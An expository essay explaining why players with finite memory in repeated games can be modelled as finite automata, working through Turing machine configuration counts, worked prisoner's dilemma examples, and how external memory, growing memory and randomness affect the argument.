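# Why agents with finite memory can be modelled as finite automata in game theory

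## Turing machines, finite automata and strategies in repeated games

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states. Its output depends on its current state, and its next state depends on its current state and latest input. Game theorists use finite automata to model players with limited memory, mostly in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice round after round. Standard theory lets a player in such a game base each move on everything that has happened so far. An automaton's only record of the past is its current state, so the number of states is a simple measure of a player's resources. The main argument for this model, from the theory of computation, is that a computer with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many different conditions, so some finite automaton behaves exactly as it does.

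### Two stage games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses these payoffs. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

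Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Li and Deng (2025) set the winner's payoff at 1 and the loser's at 0 in *Will AI Trade?*.

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. The prisoner's dilemma, when played once, has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite coin face, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other face. If players may randomise, it has an equilibrium in which each shows heads with probability one half and wins half the time.

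In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round, and after each round they see what everyone did. The number of rounds may be fixed in advance or infinite. For the infinite case, Rubinstein scores a player by the long-run average payoff per round, so gains or losses in any finite number of rounds do not affect the score.

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone claimed it, concerns the equilibria of infinitely repeated games. Any average payoffs that the players can reach by some pattern of play are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 0, since a player who always defects never gets less. Steady cooperation gives each player 2 per round, and the players can sustain it if each cooperates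 until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who defects first gains 1 in that round but gets at most 0 in every later round.

### How many strategies there are

The threat just described is a strategy, a rule that gives a player's action after every possible history of play. Neyman defines this formally in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Let $A$ be the set of all combinations of actions in the stage game. A history before round $t$ is a list of $t-1$ such combinations, and a strategy for player $i$ is a function from the set of all histories to $A_i$, the set of that player's actions.

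The definition allows a very large number of strategies. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per round, so there is one history before round 1 (the empty one), four before round 2, sixteen before round 3, and $(4^T-1)/3$ in all over $T$ rounds. A strategy chooses C or D independently after each history, so there are $2^{(4^T-1)/3}$ strategies.

Some of these strategies differ only in situations that never arise. A strategy that opens with C, for example, must still specify what the player would do after opening with D. Neyman treats strategies that always lead to the same play as one "reduced strategy", which depends only on the other player's past moves. There are $2^{2^T-1}$ reduced strategies, a much smaller number that still grows doubly exponentially in $T$.

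| Rounds | Strategies | Reduced strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
| 5 | a number of 103 digits | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | a number of about 105,000 digits | a number of 308 digits |

Neyman remarks that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Many of these strategies also require a player to process arbitrarily complex histories (Neyman and Okada, 2009). A typical strategy is a table with no pattern and an entry for every possible history. Nobody could store it or describe it any more briefly than by writing out the whole table. Yet when a theorist checks whether an outcome is an equilibrium, every one of these tables counts as a possible deviation.

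### Automata as players

One remedy is to admit only strategies that a finite automaton can carry out. The kind that game theorists use is the Moore machine, which for player $i$ has four parts:

- a finite set of states $Q$;
- an initial state $q_1$, in which the machine starts;
- an output function $f$, which assigns one of player $i$'s actions to each state;
- a transition function $g$, which gives the next state from the present state and the action that the other player has just taken.

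In round 1, the machine takes the action $f(q_1)$ while the other player takes some action $b_1$. The machine then moves to the state $q_2 = g(q_1, b_1)$. In round 2 it takes the action $f(q_2)$, moves to $g(q_2, b_2)$, and so on. The transition function does not need the machine's own past actions as inputs, because the state already determines them. Only the state carries over from one round to the next, so the player cannot distinguish between two histories that lead to the same state. The size of an automaton is its number of states.

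Rubinstein gives four machines for the prisoner's dilemma, each carrying out a familiar strategy. The names of the states are arbitrary.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | c | C | c | c |
| Tit for tat | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | c | d |
| Grim | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | d | d |
| Punish for three rounds | c | C | c | p1 |
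| | p1 | D | p2 | p2 |
| | p2 | D | p3 | p3 |
| | p3 | D | c | c |

The machines can be drawn as diagrams, with each state as a circle and each entry in the last two columns as an arrow. Always cooperate is a single circle whose arrows both lead back to it. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim is the threat that supported cooperation above, and its diagram differs from that of tit for tat by one arrow. When the other player returns to cooperation, tit for tat goes back to c, while grim stays in d for good. The machine that punishes for three rounds is more forgiving than grim but needs two more states, because it has to count the rounds of punishment and each round takes its own state.

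Suppose an opponent defects in round 3 and cooperates in every other round. All the machines cooperate in rounds 1 to 3, since none of them can react before round 4. The always-cooperate machine then keeps cooperating, tit for tat defects only in round 4, the three-round punisher defects in rounds 4, 5 and 6 before cooperating again, and grim defects from round 4 onwards. If the opponent instead defects in every round, the three-round punisher still cooperates every fourth round. The opponent then gets a repeating sequence of 3, 0, 0, 0, which averages 3/4 per round, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

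Two automata of sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$ can be in at most $m_1 \times m_2$ different pairs of states, and once a pair recurs, everything after it recurs too. Play between automata therefore always settles into a cycle, so, as Neyman notes, the long-run average payoff is always well defined.

### How automata entered game theory

From the 1950s onwards, the economist Herbert Simon argued that economics should take account of "bounded rationality", the limits on what people can know and work out, and should study the procedures people use to make decisions. Economists respected the idea more than they applied it. Rubinstein attributes this to the difficulty of building procedures into formal models and the lack of a single natural theory of them. He preferred to analyse somewhat artificial models that captured part of how people decide rather than wait for a satisfactory account.

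According to Rubinstein, Marschak and McGuire had already proposed automata as a model for economics in unpublished notes, and Aumann (1981), in *Survey of repeated games*, suggested them for repeated games. Two papers then turned the suggestion into a research programme. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, say that the two main ways game theorists still model players with limited resources come from these papers.

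When the number of rounds is fixed and known, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has both players defecting in every round, yet people in experiments often cooperate. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, addressed this discrepancy by limiting the complexity of the players' strategies. He still assumed that players maximise their payoffs, and found that cooperation could be an equilibrium under such a limit, which could be very large.

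In Rubinstein's model, a player may use a finite automaton of any size, but each state in it slightly reduces the player's payoff in every round, whether or not the state is used. The player therefore prefers the smaller of two machines that otherwise earn the same payoff. Restricting players to finite automata, without this deduction or a cap on size, leaves a large set of equilibrium payoffs, much as in the folk theorem. With the deduction, constant cooperation is no longer an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

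Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives a psychological reason for modelling players as finite automata: people do not find best replies by extensive computation but rely on simple rules of thumb, such as tit for tat, which automata can often capture. This is a fair defence for players who follow rules of thumb, but a much weaker one for a firm that runs pricing software or anyone who sits down and calculates. Rubinstein conceded that describing a player as a machine was somewhat artificial, and he regarded whether an automaton is a reasonable model of a decision maker as central to judging his results.

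### Turing machines

The natural model for a player who calculates is the Turing machine, which computer scientists use to model computation in general. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based it on a person working out a number with pencil and paper. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list, and a head that stands at one cell at a time. It also has a finite set of internal conditions, called control states, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current control state and the symbol under the head together determine what the head writes in the cell, whether it moves left or right, and the next control state.

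*Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a Turing machine with two control states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. Started on a blank tape, it prints 010101 and continues the pattern forever.

To predict what a Turing machine will do from some moment onwards, one has to know its control state, what is on the tape and where the head is. Together these make up its configuration, which contains far more than the control state. The small machine above alternates forever between two control states but is never in the same configuration twice, because the tape fills up and the head keeps moving.

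The Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, states that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A Turing machine can therefore represent any player who follows an algorithm. Much of this power comes from its tape. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), a paper on computable choice rules, describes a Turing machine as a finite state machine attached to an infinite tape that gives it an effectively infinite memory.

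Another of Turing's examples is a machine with five control states that prints 0010110111011110…, in which each block of ones is one longer than the block before. The machine uses marks on the tape to keep its place. No finite automaton working without input can print this sequence, however many states it has. If an automaton with $n$ states prints more than $n$ ones in a row, it must have been in some state twice during that run, so it will repeat the same loop and print ones forever.

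A Turing machine can do things that no finite automaton can, and the players economists most want to understand now have powerful computers. Li and Deng, who write about trade between AI agents, start with Turing machines as the general model of such an agent but switch to finite automata within a few lines. What justifies modelling a player who computes as a finite automaton?

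## The counting argument, step by step

The argument starts from the fact that no real player has unlimited memory. In an appendix, Li and Deng prove the lemma that a finite automaton can simulate any Turing machine that uses only a fixed number of tape cells to compute a sequence of outputs. Their one-paragraph proof counts the machine's configurations and then turns its rules into the automaton's transitions.

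### The lemma and its proof

Let $Q$ be the machine's set of control states, $\Gamma$ the set of symbols that a cell can hold (the blank is one of them) and $k$ the number of cells. The expressions $|Q|$ and $|\Gamma|$ stand for the number of elements in each set. The control state can be any of $|Q|$. Each cell can hold any of $|\Gamma|$ symbols, whatever the other cells hold, so there are $|\Gamma|^k$ ways to fill the tape. The head can stand at any of the $k$ cells. A configuration combines a control state, a filling of the tape and a head position, so the number of configurations is at most

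$$|Q| \times |\Gamma|^k \times k.$$

This is only an upper limit. MIT's *Recitation 05*, a set of course notes on the theory of computation, points out that a machine need not pass through all of its possible configurations.

The machine's table of rules has one entry for each pair of control state and symbol. A configuration includes the control state and the symbol under the head, so exactly one entry applies to it. Carrying out that entry changes at most one cell, moves the head by one place and sets the new control state. The result is a configuration on the same $k$ cells, so every configuration has exactly one successor.

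The rules must specify what happens when the head would move off the end of the tape. A machine that uses only $k$ cells never makes such a move, but some configurations it never reaches may call for one, and the automaton needs a transition for those too. In University of Washington course slides on machines with short tapes, the head stays where it is. If the machine halts, its final configuration can be treated as its own successor.

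The automaton then looks like this:

- it has one state for each configuration;
- its initial state is the configuration in which the Turing machine starts;
- its transitions lead from each configuration to the successor;
- its output in each state is the Turing machine's output in that configuration.

After any number of steps, the automaton is in the state that stands for the Turing machine's current configuration. This holds at the start by the choice of initial state. If it holds after $t$ steps, it also holds after $t+1$, because the Turing machine moves to the successor of its configuration and the automaton moves to the state for that successor. The two machines therefore always give the same outputs, which proves the lemma.

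The argument holds whatever the machine computes, as long as its rules are deterministic. A machine that draws truly random numbers may have no more configurations than a deterministic one, but some of those configurations have several possible successors, so an automaton could imitate it only with random transitions.

### A machine with two cells

An example machine has a tape of two cells, each holding 0 or 1, with 0 as the blank. It has two control states, a and b. It outputs C in state a and D in state b, which can be read as moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The head stays put when a rule would take it off the tape.

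| Control state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | right | b |
| a | 1 | 0 | right | a |
| b | 0 | 0 | left | a |
| b | 1 | 1 | left | a |

There are 2 control states, $2^2 = 4$ ways to fill the tape and 2 head positions, which makes 16 possible configurations. If the machine starts in state a, on cell 1 of a blank tape, it goes through the following configurations.

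| Configuration | Control state | Tape | Head on cell | Output | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 00 | 1 | C | 2 |
| 2 | b | 10 | 2 | D | 3 |
| 3 | a | 10 | 1 | C | 4 |
| 4 | a | 00 | 2 | C | 5 |
| 5 | b | 01 | 2 | D | 6 |
| 6 | a | 01 | 1 | C | 7 |
| 7 | b | 11 | 2 | D | 8 |
| 8 | a | 11 | 1 | C | 9 |
| 9 | a | 01 | 2 | C | 4 |

In configuration 1, the machine reads 0, so it writes 1, moves right and switches to b. In configuration 2, it leaves the symbol unchanged, moves left and returns to a. In configuration 4, it reads 0 in cell 2 and writes 1, but the head is at the end of the tape and cannot move right, so it stays on cell 2. In configuration 9, the machine reads 1 in cell 2 and writes 0, and again the head stays on cell 2, with the machine still in control state a. The tape now holds 00, so configuration 10 is the same as configuration 4, and the machine repeats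 configurations 4 to 9 from then on.

The machine never reaches the other seven configurations. It enters b only by moving right, which always leaves the head on cell 2, so the four configurations with b on cell 1 cannot arise. It also always writes a 1 just before entering b, so b on cell 2 with a tape of 00 cannot arise either. The last two configurations have control state a and the head on cell 2, with 10 or 11 on the tape. No configuration leads to the one with 11, and only that one leads to the one with 10.

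An automaton with nine states is enough for this starting point. The last column of the table is its transition function, and the column before it is its output function. The automaton plays C, D, C and then repeats the block C, D, C, D, C, C forever. Any machine that runs on a fixed tape without input eventually repeats a block of outputs like this. Nine states are one more than necessary, because configurations 3 and 9 both output C and lead to configuration 4, so a single state could serve for both.

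### How fast the count grows

Few machines are small enough for such a table. One with 10 control states and 2 symbols has at most 80 configurations on 2 cells, 102,400 on 10 cells and about 210 million on 20 cells. On 100 cells the number is

$$10 \times 2^{100} \times 100 \approx 1.27 \times 10^{33}.$$

Nearly all of this total comes from the tape. An eleventh control state would add a tenth to it, while one more tape cell would slightly more than double it. The list of rules stays short because 10 control states and 2 symbols need 20 entries, however long the tape is.

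The lemma shows that the automaton exists, even though nobody could write out its $10^{33}$ states. So if no finite automaton of any size can play a given strategy, no program with a fixed amount of memory can play it either. But a theorem about automata with at most 100 states does not directly apply to a program with 100 cells of memory.

### From automata back to Turing machines

Li and Deng's summary of their appendix describes Turing machines with finite memory as equivalent to finite automata, but the lemma proves only that automata can simulate the Turing machines. The converse is easy to prove. Given an automaton without inputs, we can build a Turing machine whose control states are the automaton's states. In each control state, the machine gives the automaton's output, ignores the symbol under its head, and goes to the control state that the automaton's transition function prescribes,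 so it never uses its tape. If the automaton has inputs, the machine needs one cell in which each new input appears, but it only reads that cell.

A programmer would more naturally store the automaton's state on the tape as a binary number. Two binary cells can hold four numbers, enough for the four-state machine that punishes a defection for three rounds. Either way, the two kinds of machine can produce the same behaviour, so restricting players to finite automata of any size still allows every deterministic program that runs in a fixed amount of memory.

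### An older use of the same count

Computer scientists already used this count for the linear bounded automaton, which John Myhill introduced in 1960. It is a Turing machine whose head cannot leave the part of the tape that holds the input. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 10* gives the same formula for the number of its configurations, with the input length $n$ in place of $k$.

The lecture uses the count to decide whether a given machine will accept a given input. No procedure can decide this for every Turing machine, because a machine that has not halted yet may still halt later. For a linear bounded automaton, it is enough to run the machine for $|Q| \times n \times |\Gamma|^n$ steps. If it has not accepted or rejected the input by then, it has passed through one more configuration than there are different ones, so it must have repeated one. It does the same thing each time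 it reaches that configuration, so it will loop forever without accepting or rejecting.

A linear bounded automaton gets more tape when its input is longer, whereas the lemma about players requires a $k$ that stays the same however long the game lasts. The automaton has finitely many configurations for each input, but no single number covers all inputs, so a finite automaton cannot in general replace it. The lecture also proves that no procedure can tell, for every linear bounded automaton, whether it accepts at least one input.

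### From steps to rounds

The automaton in the lemma takes no input and makes one transition for each step of the Turing machine. A player in a repeated game, however, receives the opponent's latest move as input in every round and may compute for one step or a million before acting. A Moore machine makes exactly one transition per round, so turning the player into one requires compressing all the steps of a round into a single transition.

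Suppose the Turing machine has two special control states, one for playing C and one for playing D. When it enters either state, the player takes that action and the machine pauses until the opponent moves. The opponent's move then appears in a particular cell, and the machine runs without further input until it pauses again. Because each step is deterministic, the configuration at the next pause depends only on the configuration at the last pause and the opponent's move.

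The states of the Moore machine are then the configurations in which the Turing machine can pause. The output $f(x)$ is the action the Turing machine takes at pause $x$, and $g(x, b)$ is the next pause it reaches after the opponent plays $b$. The initial state is the first pause, which the machine reaches before it has seen any move. The proof that the two machines always act alike is the same as before, with rounds in place of steps. The earlier formula for the number of configurations is still an upper limit on the number of pauses, though usually far above the actual number, because most configurations occur only in the middle of a computation.

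Goldin, Smolka and their co-authors had earlier worked out a general theory of machines that compute in rounds. In their 2004 paper, *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, a "persistent Turing machine" performs an endless series of ordinary computations, each beginning with an input and ending with an output. Its work tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next. Erkens describes the details in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University. The machine has separate tapes for input, work and output, and it returns to its start state before each new input. The many small steps between an input and an output make up one "macrostep", which corresponds to a round of a game.

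Goldin and her colleagues also prove that persistent machines can do more than machines that forget everything between computations. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who forgets everything between rounds can still copy the opponent's last move, but cannot play grim, because once the opponent returns to cooperation the player has no record of the earlier defection.

The work tape of a persistent Turing machine can grow without limit, so the lemma does not cover the model as it stands. Fixing the tape's length makes the number of states finite, which guarantees that a finite automaton can do the same job. Some machines with growing tapes also behave like finite automata. Erkens gives the example of a machine that copies every input onto its work tape and reports whether the total number of a's so far is odd or even. It uses more tape in every round, although a single bit would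 be enough to remember the answer.

### Strategies with N bits

If a machine begins every round in the same control state and with its head on the same cell, only the contents of the tape can carry information from one round to the next. The factors for control state and head position then drop out of the formula, leaving $|\Gamma|^k$, or $2^N$ for $N$ binary cells. For the machine with 100 cells and 10 control states, this reduces the number of states from $1.27 \times 10^{33}$ to $1.27 \times 10^{30}$.

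Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, build their model of a player in this way. They write 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Between rounds the player keeps $N$ bits of information, and a function called trans does the rest:

$$(a_i, b_i) = \text{trans}(o_{i-1}, b_{i-1}).$$

Here $o_{i-1}$ is the opponent's move in the previous round and $b_{i-1}$ is the string of bits that the player has kept. The function returns the player's action $a_i$ for the current round and the new bits $b_i$. In round 1 there is no previous move, so they set the move and all the bits to 0. They remark that programmers typically write game-playing software this way, so that the program records some information and updates it after each of the opponent's moves, without going back over the whole history.

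Their "in-place strategy" is a Turing machine that computes this function on $N+1$ cells. At the start of a round, the cells hold the opponent's last move and the $N$ stored bits. When the machine halts, the same cells hold the player's action and the new bits. The machine must halt on every input and use no other tape. Chen and Tang (2015) had already set out the same model in a shorter paper, also titled *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*.

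In this model, the strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds needs two stored bits. The value 11 means that the player is cooperating, while 10, 01 and 00 mean that the player is punishing, with two, one or no rounds of punishment left after the current one.

| Stored bits | If the opponent cooperated | If the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | keep 11, play C | store 10, play D |
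| 10 | store 01, play D | store 01, play D |
| 01 | store 00, play D | store 00, play D |
| 00 | store 11, play C | store 11, play C |

If the bits are 11 and the opponent cooperated, the machine does not change them. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from the number they represent, and 00 becomes 11. It plays C if the result is 11 and D if not. The model's starting value of 00 happens to suit this strategy, because the player then stores 11 and cooperates in round 1. If the opponent defects only in round 3, the bits after rounds 3 to 7 are 11, 10, 01, 00 and 11. The player therefore defects in rounds 4, 5 and 6, as Rubinstein's four-state machine does.

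Subtraction takes several steps. While the head moves along the three cells, the machine must store whether the opponent cooperated and whether it still has to borrow, which it can do in its control state. Every round starts from the same control state, so this information does not carry over and adds no states to the automaton.

In this example, the new bits determine the action, with 11 giving C and the other three combinations giving D. This need not be true in general. A player with no stored bits can play the opponent's last move, so the action depends entirely on the input. As an automaton, this player has $2^0 = 1$ state if outputs belong to transitions (a Mealy machine), but needs two states, one for each action, if outputs belong to states (a Moore machine). Similarly, an in-place strategy with $N$ bits has at most $2^N$ states as a Mealy machine and at most $2^{N+1}$ as a Moore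 machine, whose states must record the action as well as the bits. Li and Deng's proof allows outputs on either states or transitions, and the choice makes a difference of at most one bit here.

The player with no stored bits is almost tit for tat, but it opens by defecting because the model's fictitious move before round 1 is a defection. One stored bit lets the player open by cooperating, as tit for tat does. The bit is 0 before round 1 and 1 from then on, and the player cooperates when it is 0 and copies the opponent's last move when it is 1.

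Chen and colleagues present their machines as a more realistic alternative to finite automata, which they consider too limited. Their example is a player who defects if and only if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. No finite automaton can do this in an infinitely repeated game. Suppose an automaton with $n$ states could, and consider opponents who open with $0, 1, \ldots, n$ defections. Two of these $n+1$ histories, with $i$ and $j$ defections and $i < j$, must lead to the same state. Now let both opponents cooperate $i$ times. The player should cooperate with the first, who has defected and cooperated equally often, and defect against the second, who has defected $j - i$ more times than cooperated. But the automaton is in the same state in both cases, so it has to take the same action.

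The argument also applies to an in-place strategy, since any strategy with $N$ bits is a finite automaton. Chen and colleagues' restriction on memory therefore rules out the example they use to criticise automata. In a game of 1,000 rounds, though, a finite automaton can handle the example, because the difference between defections and cooperations always lies between −999 and 999 when the player has to act, and 11 bits can keep track of it. Chen and colleagues' model does measure a player's size differently. They add the $N$ stored bits to the number of bits needed to write down the machine's rules, whereas game theorists who use automata count states.

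They also use the correspondence between bits and configurations in the opposite direction. In a proof about how much computation it takes to find best replies, a strategy's stored bits describe the configuration of another Turing machine, and the strategy carries out one step of that machine per round. A player who does very little in each round can thus complete a long computation over many rounds. For this proof they replace the in-place machine with a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations with $N+1$ inputs and $N+1$ outputs.

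*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, 2026) applies the same count to recurrent neural networks, which read their input piece by piece and carry an internal state forward. An internal state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ values, so Zubić treats the network as a machine with finitely many states. Adding a tool with finite memory does not change this, provided that the network and the tool exchange only a finite set of commands and replies. If the tool's memory has $|M|$ possible states, the network can do the tool's work itself with at most $\lceil \log_2 |M| \rceil$ more bits plus a constant, because the bits add when the numbers of states multiply.

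### Machines that never answer

The argument went from computation steps to rounds of the game by assuming that the machine always produces a move. A Turing machine can also run forever without producing one, and then it does not define a strategy.

Let $K$ be the number of possible configurations of a machine with a fixed tape. As with a linear bounded automaton, the machine receives no input while it is working out an answer, so if it has not answered within $K$ steps, it never will. For the two-cell machine above, $K$ is 16. Someone who knew only how many control states, symbols and cells it has could be certain after 16 steps that it was repeating itself, although the first repetition comes after 9.

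Chen and colleagues build this limit into their model. They place any Turing machine $M$ under a rule that stops it if it tries to use a cell outside its tape, or if it has not halted after

$$|Q| \times n \times 2^n$$

steps, where $n = N+1$ is the number of cells. Whatever is then on the tape counts as the output. A machine with 10 control states and 3 cells, for example, gets 240 steps. The rule never affects a genuine in-place strategy, which stays on its tape and always halts, and so cannot repeat a configuration. For a faulty machine, the rule produces an action where there would otherwise have been none. Every Turing machine therefore yields a strategy, and nobody has to check in advance whether it halts.

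Persistent Turing machines follow a different convention. As Erkens explains, a machine that fails to answer enters a special state with a special output and stays there, whatever inputs follow. In a game, that output would have to be one of the player's actions, such as defection. An automaton needs only one additional state to represent this behaviour.

Enforcing the limit requires a counter, which for the machine with 100 cells would need about 110 bits, more than the tape holds. But the counter starts from zero in every round, so it carries nothing over and does not increase the number of states. At a billion steps per second, $1.27 \times 10^{33}$ steps would take about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years, so a real player would face a much shorter deadline. If the deadline is a fixed number of steps, the player is still a finite automaton, because the contents of the tape when time runs out depend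 only on the contents at the start of the round and on the opponent's last move.

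## What counts as the agent's memory

The counting argument applies to a player whose entire storage fits on $k$ cells, where $k$ stays the same however long the game lasts. Storage must include everything that can carry information about earlier rounds into a later one, except the opponent's latest move, which the automaton receives as input. The argument may not apply to a program with a very small workspace if the program can also write or look things up elsewhere.

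### Past moves as storage

The record of the game is one such place, because half of its entries are the player's own choices. Chen and colleagues noticed this when they considered players who can read the whole history but whose workspace grows only logarithmically with the history's length. After a million rounds, such a workspace holds a few 20-bit numbers, enough to record the current round number and point to some earlier rounds.

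Yet this player can do roughly what a program can do in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It treats the computation as a circuit, in which each logical operation, or gate, turns the results of earlier gates into a new 0 or 1. In each round the player computes one gate's result and plays it, cooperating for 1 and defecting for 0. When a later gate needs that result, the player looks up the move in the history. A circuit with a million gates takes a million rounds, and storing all its results would take a million bits. Because the player can read them from the history, it needs to store only a few 20-bit numbers.

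Moves that serve as notes are still moves, so they may lower the player's payoff in a game of fixed length. If only the long-run average payoff of an infinite game matters, any finite number of these moves will not lower it.

Rereading the history does not help a player whose workspace has a fixed size and is blank at the start of each round. By a standard theorem, a machine with constant workspace recognises only regular languages, even if it can go back and forth over its input. These are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. Cui, Wei and He (2026) apply the theorem to language models in *Position*. Chen and colleagues describe a strategy by the set of histories after which it cooperates. If that set is regular, an automaton can play the strategy by reading each move once, as it occurs.

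This changes if the player can leave a bookmark in the history. Suppose that each round it reads the old move at the bookmark, plays a new move that depends on it, and moves the bookmark forward. Its past moves then form a queue, with new moves added at the end and old ones read from the front. An automaton with an unlimited queue is a Post machine, which can compute anything a Turing machine can, as Li and Wang (2025) explain in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. Even if the player has only a few control states, the bookmark's position is a number that can grow without limit.

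Chen and colleagues abandoned the model in which a player can read the history of play, because they doubted that a player with so little memory could store that history. In their model, a player stores $N$ bits and sees only the opponent's last move, so it cannot use the history as extra memory.

### Notes, files and other players

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide to building AI agents, models an agent as a language model that chooses actions, a memory store, a function that retrieves entries from the store and a function that writes to it. This model has the same structure as a Turing machine, with the store in place of the tape. The counting argument applies to the agent and its store together. A player with 10 bits of its own memory and a file of 1,000 bits is an automaton with at most $2^{1010}$ states. If the file can grow without limit, the number of states has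 no upper bound, however simple the player is.

An opponent can also serve as storage. For example, a two-state automaton can open with C and then always play the opposite of its opponent's last move. Without input, two states cannot produce a cycle longer than two moves. Against tit for tat, however, this automaton repeats C, D, D, C forever, because tit for tat plays each of the automaton's moves back one round later. The two machines have four joint states and pass through all of them.

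The player's strategy still needs only two states, since a strategy only specifies what to do after each possible series of the opponent's moves. Predicting the actual sequence of play requires counting the opponent's states as well. But if a player can send a message to an assistant outside the game and get it back ten rounds later, the assistant's memory counts as part of the player's.

### Memory that grows during play

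The player who defects only when the opponent has defected more often than cooperated can play 1,000 rounds with 11 bits of memory, but needs 21 bits for a million rounds and 31 for a billion. Its memory is finite at any moment, and for any given round, some finite automaton reproduces its play up to that round. But the lemma requires a single automaton that reproduces its play for all rounds, and none exists.

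A clock has the same effect. Neyman mentions time-dependent automata, whose action depends on both the state and the round number. Such a machine can play any fixed sequence with a single state, including Turing's sequence of ever longer blocks of ones. The round number then serves as an unlimited memory that the player reads but never writes to.

In some games, a player does better if its memory can grow. In the Big Match, which Blackwell and Ferguson analysed in 1968, one player predicts in each round whether the other will choose left or right, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The first time the player predicts that the other will choose right, the score from that round repeats forever. With unlimited memory and random choices, the predicting player can guarantee an average score as close to 1/2 as desired. Neyman reports that no finite automaton can do this,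 even if it randomises its actions, and neither can a random choice among such automata.

The speed at which memory grows can also affect which Nash equilibria exist. Chen and colleagues consider infinitely repeated games in which both players can read the history and have a workspace of order $f(n)$ when the history has length $n$, with $f$ at least logarithmic. Raising this limit to a faster-growing function $g$ adds some Nash equilibria and removes others. Their proof uses a strategy in which a player poses questions during the game and defects forever after a wrong answer. The questions are hard enough that the other player needs the larger workspace to answer all of them.

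Li and Deng also let capacity tend to infinity, but the lemma still holds because capacity is fixed within each game. Their "almost rational" players face a series of separate infinite games and have a larger capacity in later games than in earlier ones, at least eventually.

### Seeds and coin tosses

A program that needs random-looking moves usually computes them from a seed, a starting number that it keeps in memory and updates by a fixed rule. A toy generator might start at 0 and, in each round, replace its number $x$ with the remainder when $5x+3$ is divided by 8. It runs through 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and returns to 0. A player of matching pennies who shows heads for numbers below 4 and tails for the rest plays HHHTTTTH repeatedly. Half of the moves are heads, but the player is an ordinary automaton with eight states. Giving a player a better generator with $s$ bits of memory multiplies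 the player's number of states by up to $2^s$, and the player remains deterministic.

Machines that use true randomness are of a different kind, and Neyman distinguishes two types. A mixed-action automaton chooses its action at random, with probabilities that depend on its state, while its current state and the players' actions determine its next state. A probabilistic-transition automaton takes a fixed action in each state but chooses its next state at random. Someone who knows a mixed-action automaton and has watched the game can always work out its current state. With random transitions, the observer may be unable to do this, because two states with the same action can lead to different behaviour later.

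Any mixed-action automaton with $m$ states has an equivalent with random transitions and at most $m \times |A_i|$ states, where $|A_i|$ is the number of the player's actions. Each new state records an old state together with the action drawn for it. (If the first action is random, the initial state must be random too.)

A player who tosses a fair coin in every round needs only one state, with random actions. Neyman notes that a single state of this kind can do something that no random choice among deterministic finite automata can, whatever their sizes. Coin tossing is an example because it produces any given infinite sequence of actions with probability zero. There are only countably many deterministic finite automata, so a random choice among them must select at least one with positive probability. Against an opponent who always shows heads, that automaton plays one particular sequence,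 which therefore also has positive probability.

Li and Deng set randomness aside because AI agents typically use pseudo-randomness, for instance with a fixed seed, and because they expect the gap to become negligible in the long run. An agent with a fixed seed is deterministic, so there is no gap. With true coin tosses, however, the gap grows in the long run. In matching pennies, a one-state player with a fair coin wins half the time on average against any opponent. Neyman observes that a deterministic automaton of any size loses every round from some point on to a sufficiently large opponent. An opponent that knows the generator and seed of the eight-state player above can win every round against it.

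Li and Deng acknowledge that their results would need adapting if agents could truly randomise. In matching pennies, they find that deterministic players of equal capacity never reach an equilibrium, whereas two players who each flip a fair coin are in equilibrium whatever their capacities. The assumption that agents are deterministic suits a program that gets its random numbers from a stored seed, but not one that keeps drawing on noise from its hardware, because that noise is not in its memory.

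### Computers and language models

A physical computer with $M$ bits of storage, counting those in its processor and disks, has at most $2^M$ states. For 16 gigabytes of working memory alone, which is about 137 billion bits, $2^M$ has about 41 billion digits.

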